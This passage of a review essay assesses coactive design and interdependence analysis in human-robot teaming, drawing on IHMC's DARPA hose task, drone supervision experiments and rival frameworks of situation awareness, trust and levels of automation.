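Johnson and colleagues explain their design using the first part of the hose task, in which the robot had to walk up to the hose and pick it up. The delay prevented the operator from helping the robot balance, so the team worked hard on making its walking reliable. The operator could easily recognise the hose, so the team did not write software for that. Neither the operator nor the robot could position the hand completely reliably, so the team let either do it.

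The robot still needed the hose's location. The operator placed a virtual hose in a three-dimensional model of the scene and dragged it to match the sensor data. If the virtual hose later drifted from the real one, the operator could see that the robot's estimate of its own position was wrong and correct the estimate by dragging the virtual hose back. The operator made 34 such corrections during the five hose runs.

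A virtual arm showed where the real arm would go, in green if the real arm could reach the position and in red if it could not. The operator used the virtual arm for 99% of arm commands. The other 1% required control of individual joints, and Johnson and colleagues say that three of the five runs would have failed without joint control. A designer who looked only at how often people used each control might have removed joint control.

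### The script that failed

During development, the team tried to automate the grasp completely. They recorded the movements from a successful attempt and had the robot replay them. This failed repeatedly. The robot could not check whether it was holding the hose, and the operator, who could have checked, no longer had the chance.

The team then made the script pause after each step and show the next movement. The operator could now see a problem before it happened, but could respond only by abandoning the script and recording a new one. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step.

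In the competition, the team used 50 scripts over five hose runs, an average of 10 per run. Half of the scripts ran without intervention. In each run, the operator paused about nine times to check a script and corrected about seven actions. Eight scripts still failed, and the team recovered each time.

Those recoveries probably mattered a great deal. If each script has a 16% chance of failing, failures are independent, and a run needs ten scripts that all work, the team might have expected to finish only about 17% of runs (0.84¹⁰) without any way to recover. The true figure would probably have been lower, because the 16% failure rate already includes the benefit of the operator's corrections.

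Flexibility also helped in one driving run when the car left the road on a sharp turn and had to back away from a building. The automatic method for selecting reverse failed because a jolt had moved the robot out of position. The operator could see what was wrong and put the car into reverse another way.

### What the win can show

All the teams used the same simulated robot, so better hardware does not explain IHMC's win. Worcester's robot fell as often as IHMC's but scored 13 points fewer, so a steadier walk does not obviously explain the gap either. In both respects, this is a better comparison than most robot competitions provide.

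But the teams also differed in their programmers, operators, experience and software. IHMC might still have won with a different design method, because of its walking algorithm or its operator's skill. Rivals may have given their operators similar controls without calling the approach coactive design. Johnson and colleagues concede that a creative designer could have invented the same features without their method, but argue that the method makes such results repeatable.

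The hose script counts somewhat against that argument, because the team was using coactive design and still built a script that removed the operator's check. The table gave a good explanation of the failure but did not prevent it. Coactive design does call for re-examining the whole system after each change, and the team fixed the script by doing so.

Some of the team's choices also depended on the technology of 2013. Johnson and colleagues thought that software would never recognize a hose as reliably as a person does. Computer vision has since improved enough that a team today might reasonably give that job to the robot. The operator would then need a way to notice when the robot had picked out the wrong object.

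Differences in robot hardware also complicate the comparison. In DARPA's 2015 finals, IHMC came second to a team from KAIST, a South Korean university. Both completed all eight tasks, but KAIST was faster. Its robot could kneel and roll on wheels, while IHMC's had to walk, so the ranking is weak evidence of which team had designed the better partnership between operator and robot.

An experimenter could isolate the effect of interdependence analysis by giving several groups of engineers the same robot and the same amount of time, and randomly assigning half the groups to use the method. Operators who did not know which groups had used it would then test all the designs. This would be expensive with humanoid robots, but student engineers could do it with the block game in a few weeks.

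### How automation can make a team worse

The hose task shows more about how automation goes wrong than about how much the method helps. The team's failures and those in the block game fall into three patterns that a designer can look for.

Automation can disrupt something that already works. The operator could check the robot's grasp until the script removed the opportunity. Uber also disrupted a working system when it switched off the Volvo's emergency braking. A designer who automates a step therefore needs to know what else people were doing during it. The operator's glance at the robot's hand would be easy to leave off a task list because it moves nothing.

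At setting 4, the agent always did sensible work, but its help was opaque to its partner, who could not plan around it. Better algorithms would not have fixed this, because the agent's decisions were already good given what it knew.

Finally, a solution can be incomplete. Pausing the script made the robot's next movement visible and predictable, but the operator still couldn't change it. A team that had tested only whether the operator noticed problems would have judged this version a success. The useful test is whether the operator can notice a problem and then finish the job.

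The US Marine Corps has studied similar questions in a research project on robots that work alongside marines. In *Unmanned Tactical Autonomous Control and Collaboration Coactive Design*, Zach applied coactive design to this project, including to the information that people and machines need to exchange. In *Machines and Marines Collaborating*, Boger proposed further studies of the fire team, a small infantry unit. Boger states that interdependent teams are more effective and efficient, and then that the researchers "seek to show that" for the fire team.

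People outside IHMC found the method useful on a practical military problem, which is encouraging. But Zach and Boger's work is evidence of interest in the method and doesn't show that it improves performance. A team designed from a thorough list of requirements may perform no better than one designed from a different list.

### What other researchers have found

Research on human teams only partly supports the idea that designing for interdependence improves performance. *Increasing Robot Autonomy Effectively Using the Science of Teams* (Schuster and Jentsch, 2013) reports limited support for a direct link between task interdependence and team performance, so making people depend on each other more is not a reliable way to improve a team. It also cites a meta-analysis by LePine and colleagues in which good teamwork was more strongly related to effectiveness when tasks were more interdependent.

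Schuster and Jentsch nevertheless propose that greater interdependence could keep operators aware of what an autonomous robot is doing. Suppose an operator and a robot watch separate rooms in one building, and people in the robot's room can affect those in the operator's room. The operator then has a reason to exchange information with the robot, because doing so advances the mission. If they watch separate buildings, talking to the robot distracts the operator, who will probably do less of it. The same reasoning could apply where the robot works somewhere too dangerous for people, because the operator and robot can depend on each other's information without sharing the physical work.

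Schuster and Jentsch's idea differs from Johnson and Bradshaw's. To test it, an experimenter would change the task, whereas a test of Johnson and Bradshaw's would keep the task the same and change what the partners can see, predict and direct. The players in the block game depended on each other at every setting, since they were filling the same order of blocks and using the same doors, but they lacked ways to manage that dependence. Schuster and Jentsch nevertheless describe the game as a case of high autonomy without task interdependence. They present their proposals as hypotheses for future research.

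The results on autonomy were more mixed in an experiment with drones than in the block game. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues had people supervise four simulated drones searching for soldiers along several routes. Each person had to make sure every soldier was correctly marked as friendly, enemy or neutral, and then choose a route with no enemies. The drones missed two targets in each mission, and in missions where they classified targets, they also mislabelled two. The 41 people in the analysis each tried four conditions.

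| Condition | What the drone did after finding a target | What the person did | Wrong route chosen | Effectiveness rating, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reported it | Chose a category and confirmed it | 4 of 41 | 3.7 |
| Advice | Suggested a category | Chose a category and confirmed it | 0 of 41 | 3.3 |
| Consent | Selected a category in the menu | Confirmed or changed it | 1 of 41 | 4.1 |
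| Veto | Classified it and filed the result | Could review and change it | 2 of 41 | 3.7 |

People identified more targets correctly under consent and veto than under manual and advice, and they had less stress and a lower workload. Consent and veto did not differ significantly on any of these measures, so the results showed no sign of the decline that Johnson and colleagues had predicted at the highest level of autonomy. But even under veto, the drones had less autonomy than at setting 4 of the block game, because they displayed every decision they made.

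A high score under veto is also weak evidence of teamwork. The drones found 24 of 26 targets and labelled 22 of those correctly, so a person who did nothing would have had about 85% of targets marked correctly. As autonomy increased, the average score improved, but more people left the drones' wrong labels uncorrected, and under veto people found the fewest of the targets the drones had missed. This is close to the trade-off that research on levels of automation predicts.

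Rebensky and colleagues compared levels of autonomy and did not set out to test interdependence analysis, but their comparison of advice and consent is relevant to it. In both conditions, the drone gave the same recommendation and the person had the final say. The main difference was that the menu already showed the drone's answer under consent, where people performed better (*p* = 0.016) and had less workload. Some of this gain may have come from accepting a preselected answer that was usually right. But the two designs offer almost the same observability, predictability and directability, so a designer who checked only those three properties would have had little reason to prefer one to the other.

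## Can interdependence unify the field?

Johnson and Bradshaw make three claims about interdependence. The first is that it gives researchers a shared vocabulary into which they can translate awareness, trust and levels of automation. The second is that analysing it is a useful way to design teams. The third and boldest is that it explains and predicts results that the separate concepts do not. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, engineers could benefit from an interdependence table even if the theory behind it were wrong, just as sailors navigated well for centuries by treating the stars as lights on a sphere around the Earth.

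### A shared vocabulary

Levels of automation translate fairly easily into terms of interdependence, because a level mostly determines who is responsible for what. Situation awareness is harder to translate because it includes comprehension, which doesn't correspond to observability, predictability or directability. An operator who can see that every fuel pump is on may still not know whether a tank is filling or emptying. A designer who checked only for those three properties might record the pumps as observable and miss this problem.

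Johnson and Bradshaw could answer that observing includes understanding, since they say that a partner has to attend to a signal, perceive it and interpret it before it counts as observed. But "poor observability" would then cover both a warning light that nobody can see and one that nobody can understand, and those faults need different repairs. The transparency model from the US Army Research Laboratory avoids this problem by putting the machine's reasons on a separate level, and an interdependence analysis could do the same.

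Observability is also a property of the system, while awareness is a person's state at a given moment. Two operators can sit at the same screen and know different amounts. Johnson and Bradshaw have a good reply, since they say only that observability supports awareness. But if so, researchers still need both concepts, and still have to freeze the task and ask people what they know.

Awareness can fall as observability rises. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) had 24 US Army aviators do four cockpit-like tasks at once, while software could take over a task if it calculated that their workload was too high. One display showed what the automation was doing and why, and the other showed much less. The aviators had better comprehension and projection with the less informative display (*p* = 0.005), and the more informative one increased their workload.

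Johnson and Bradshaw call for sufficient support, not the maximum, so they could argue that the fuller display gave too much. They may well be right, since the display was one more panel to scan during four other tasks. But they would have to specify how much support is too much before seeing the results. Otherwise they could attribute any failure to excessive support, and no experiment could count against the framework.

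Trust depends on the person and the stakes as well as on the machine. Chien, Lewis and colleagues (2016), in *Relation between trust attitudes towards automation, Hofstede’s cultural dimensions and big five*, found that individual differences affected trust in automation among people in the United States, Taiwan and Turkey. A wary operator might therefore distrust a machine even when its every action is visible, and so might any operator when the stakes are high, as in searching a nursery. Johnson and Bradshaw's framework allows for an operator's wariness, because trust helps to shape the team's plan, but it does not specify how much disposition matters, or when.

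Chien, Lewis and colleagues (2020) offer a more definite rule in *Influence of Culture, Transparency, Trust, and Degree of Automation on Automation Use*. They expect trust to affect the use of a machine mainly when information is missing. In their thermostat example, someone who can see the temperature, the setting and whether the furnace is on can predict what the thermostat will do, while someone who has only an on-off switch has to rely on beliefs about how it works.

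They tested this with 360 people, 120 from each of the same three countries, who directed five simulated drones. One version of the software highlighted dangerous routes, another asked permission to change them, and a third did both. They predicted that people would trust the versions with highlighting more, and that people who could see the danger would accept more route changes and rely less on trust when deciding whether to accept them. They report that the results confirmed all three predictions. This is probably the route-planner experiment that Lyons and colleagues cite, so it should not count as a second piece of evidence. Johnson and Bradshaw could add the rule to their framework, but the framework does not already imply it.

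Some of the vocabulary has spread beyond the people who proposed it. Choudhuri and colleagues, writing about office work, summarise interdependence as requiring the ability to observe, predict and direct a machine. They add that researchers still dispute whether a machine that meets these requirements is a teammate. "Interdependence" itself has been less successful as a common term. Hughes and Habli use it to name just one of six characteristics of a team, which also include leadership and communication structure.

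### A design method

Johnson and Bradshaw list uses of the method in ground, aerial and humanoid robots, software agents, network security and space applications. Some of the analyses found specific faults. Zach's analysis found five missing feedback loops in a plan to give small Marine Corps units surveillance from uncrewed systems. Beierl and Tschirley's analysis found that adding a robot to a fire team would block some of the ways marines normally communicate.

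An engineer could act on either finding before building anything, which is an advantage over waiting for a field trial. But each analyst applied only one method to one system, and an analysis of what the marines needed to be aware of might have revealed the same missing feedback. Interdependence analysis seems useful, but there is no evidence yet that it is better than the alternatives.

### Two explanations for the costs of automation

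The out-of-the-loop problem is the best test of the claim that interdependence explains results. Johnson and Bradshaw attribute the problem to poor support for coordination (the support explanation).

Donald Norman (1989) made much the same argument decades earlier in *The "Problem" of Automation*, blaming poor feedback rather than too much automation. He thought the automation of the time was powerful enough to take over from people but could not handle every abnormality or give the continual feedback that human colleagues naturally give each other. Norman reached this conclusion without a theory of interdependence, so the support explanation could be correct without showing that the theory is needed.

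The rival involvement explanation, which develops Endsley and Kiris's suggestion about passivity, is that people attend less to work they are not doing, however good the display. Johnson and Bradshaw quote an observation that people are less aware of changes another agent makes, whether machine or person, than of changes they make themselves. They attribute this to opaque systems. But people can usually see and question a human colleague, so the observation fits the involvement explanation at least as well.

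The design suggested for the block game, which crosses high and low automation with good and poor support, could also separate these two explanations. Suppose operators supervise a search robot. With low automation they choose each room, and with high automation the robot chooses. Poor support reports only which rooms are finished. Good support also shows the robot's plan, reasons and sensor readings, and lets the operator redirect it. The experimenters freeze the mission at random moments to test the operators' awareness. Late in the mission, the heat sensor starts missing warm shapes without triggering an alarm, and the experimenters time how long each operator takes to notice and recover.

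These invented figures show the share of awareness questions that operators would answer correctly under each explanation.

| Automation and support | If support is the cause | If involvement is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Low automation, poor support | 70% | 70% |
| Low automation, good support | 80% | 80% |
| High automation, poor support | 50% | 50% |
| High automation, good support | 78% | 60% |

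With poor support, high automation lowers scores by 20 percentage points under either explanation. With good support, the drop shrinks to 2 points if support is the cause but stays at 20 if involvement is. Recovery times should follow the same pattern. A score of 70% in the bottom row would mean good support had halved the drop, and both explanations would be partly right.

The experimenters could also have some people watch a live copy of another operator's screen without making any decisions. Watchers and operators would see the same things, so the display could not explain any difference in what they knew.

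Directing a machine is a form of involvement, so an operator who constantly redirects a highly automated robot is in effect using low automation. The experimenters would have to record how often operators did this. If operators ignored a good display, defenders of the support explanation could say it was not good enough, so researchers on both sides should approve the display before anyone collects data.

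### The closest studies

The drone experiment by Chien and colleagues comes closest, with three of the four combinations: low automation with good information (highlighting alone), high automation with little information, and high automation with good information. But it mainly concerned trust and whether people accepted the new routes. The only errors were false alerts from the conflict-detection software. The route planner was completely reliable, so the experiment could not show how well people recover when a planner fails.

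In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) tested recovery in a simulated air traffic control task. When the automation missed a conflict between aircraft, people who had been using the lower degree of automation resolved it faster. Slower recovery is the usual drawback of high automation, but researchers cannot identify its cause by varying only the degree of automation.

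Other researchers have kept the machine's role the same and varied what it displays. In *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member*, 60 people monitored a robot while looking for threats. They were more aware of what the robot was doing, and trusted it more, when its display gave more of its reasoning and predictions. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* reviewed 17 studies, nine of which measured awareness. Some of these found that transparency improved awareness, and the rest found no effect. These results rule out the most extreme form of the involvement explanation, in which the display makes no difference, but they don't show how much a good display can reduce the drawbacks of automation.

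A display can also help people use a machine when it works without helping them notice when it fails. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, people accepted correct advice 94% of the time with a highly transparent aid and 88% with a moderately transparent one. The extra transparency helped most when the aid was less reliable. But it did not make people significantly better at rejecting wrong advice, which matters more when automation fails.

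The kind of information matters too, so experimenters can't treat good support as a single quantity to increase or decrease. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) found that people performed better in a simulated task of avoiding collisions at sea when the instructions explained which features of the situation the aid considered. Showing the aid's confidence beside each recommendation did not help.

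Vogl and colleagues also varied how the automation took over a task. In some sessions it suggested the change and the aviator activated it, and in others it switched by itself. The aviators kept much better comprehension when they activated the change themselves (*p* < 0.001), a larger effect than the display had. Either explanation could account for this result, since the choice gave aviators more control over the machine and made them think about the change.

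### Rival frameworks

Mica Endsley's 2017 human-autonomy system oversight model centres on situation awareness. The display, the level of automation, trust, workload and engagement all affect the person's awareness, which in turn affects how well they can oversee the machine and step in. Endsley adds that the more reliable the automation is, the less likely people are to be ready when it fails. Because the model includes both support and involvement, it would predict a mixed result from the crossed experiment. This is probably realistic, but a model with so many influences is hard to prove wrong unless it also gives their sizes. It also deals mainly with a person watching a machine, and less with what information the machine needs about the person.

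Lou and colleagues likewise use situation awareness to connect other theories, extending it to the whole team. They match theories of people's attitudes toward AI with perception, theories of learning with comprehension, and research on explanations with comprehension and, to some extent, projection. They treat trust as a condition that makes shared awareness possible. They make these connections easily, which weakens the case for interdependence as a common language. If researchers can describe the field in terms of awareness about as well as in terms of interdependence, success with either one does not show which concept is more basic.

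Rino Falcone and Cristiano Castelfranchi describe networks of dependence and trust. One agent depends on another if it has a goal it cannot reach alone and the other has the missing skill or resource. Trust helps determine which possible partner an agent relies on. Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish actual dependencies from those the agents believe exist. For example, an operator who wrongly believes that only one robot can climb the stairs may wait for it while another capable robot stands idle. Johnson and Bradshaw's framework could use this distinction, since many coordination failures begin with a mistaken belief about who needs what. But a designer would have to know what every party believes about every other, and those beliefs change during the work. Falcone and Castelfranchi were still planning to simulate the model when they presented it.

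William Lawless explains teamwork using entropy, a measure of disorder in physics. When individuals become a team, they give up some freedom to act separately, which Lawless describes as a fall in entropy. A team whose members fit together well can then put more of its energy into the work. On this account, researchers cannot understand a team by studying its members one at a time. The National Academies agree that a team's performance is more than the sum of individual performances, but that claim does not depend on thermodynamics. To use the theory to predict which of two crews will do better, researchers need a practical way to measure a crew's entropy beforehand. Lawless and his co-editors concede that the trade-off between a team's structure and its performance may be a mathematical dead end.

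Lawless also uses the word "interdependence" differently from Johnson and Bradshaw. He analysed the 2018 Uber crash and concluded that the car and its operator were independent. By their definition, the two were interdependent because the car needed someone to watch the road, and the problem was that nothing supported this dependence.

Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz, in *Autonomy Reconsidered*, review a long line of work that treats autonomy as a relationship. On this view, Sheridan's levels describe who may start, stop or interrupt a machine's behaviour, not what the machine is capable of. Their own definition begins with capability, however. They consider every course of events that a robot's program could produce within a time limit, and define

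fulfilment = courses that reach the goal / all possible courses

A robot that reaches its goal in 60 of 100 possible courses has a fulfilment of 0.6. Suppose an operator's help raises this to 0.9 but distracts the operator, whose own successes fall from 50 courses to 35. The team gains 30 successes and loses 15, so the help is worthwhile if both jobs matter equally. This calculation measures the loss caused by coordination, which the colours in an interdependence analysis do not.

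The theory includes relationships because partners can help or obstruct each other. In simulations with 50, 100 or 200 robots searching for a goal, a larger share of the robots reached it as the group grew when there were no obstacles. With obstacles, the share fell from about 20% in groups of 50 to only a few percent in groups of 200. Goodrich and colleagues attribute this drop to the obstacles breaking up the network through which robots passed on the goal's location. However, they set the number of obstacles in proportion to the number of robots, so the larger groups also faced more obstacles. A bigger weakness for human-machine teams is that the theory does not explain what people notice or whom they trust. It can represent a distracted operator as a loss of successes, but it cannot predict the distraction.

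### Has the field converged?

Recent reviews suggest that interdependence hasn't unified the field. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025) compares itself with six reviews published since 2021. One is organised around shared mental models, another around a team's inputs, processes and outcomes, and others around social factors, ethics and trust, or communication. The paper then adds its own framework, based on how teams change over time. Hughes and Habli grouped 54 experiments by team structure and found that eight each had a combination of characteristics that no other experiment shared.

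In *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) read 86 papers in full to see whether reviewers can properly combine them. Of the 74 that looked like central evidence from their titles and abstracts, the full reading showed that 36 were not. The word "team" did not reliably indicate what a paper studied, since 14 of 27 papers about one person and one AI used the language of teams or collaboration, as did 20 of 23 about groups of people. In one example, a doctor reviews videos with an AI's advice, while in another, a simulated intensive care team coordinates with an AI agent. Both are relevant to human-AI teaming, but only the second is direct evidence about how several clinicians coordinate. Shi and colleagues chose their papers to expose such differences, so the proportions may not hold for the whole field.

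Only 20 of the 86 papers specified who could see the AI's output. Observability depends on who can see what, so readers cannot fully reconstruct it from the other 66. This makes it difficult to test Johnson and Bradshaw's explanation by reanalysing old experiments, even if researchers agreed on the terms.

Researchers agree more about what to record than about theory. Shi and colleagues want reviewers to check, before combining studies, who can see an AI's output, who controls it and who is responsible for the result. Visibility and control closely resemble Johnson and Bradshaw's observability and directability. The resemblance is not entirely independent support for Johnson and Bradshaw, because both groups drew on Herbert Clark's work on common ground.
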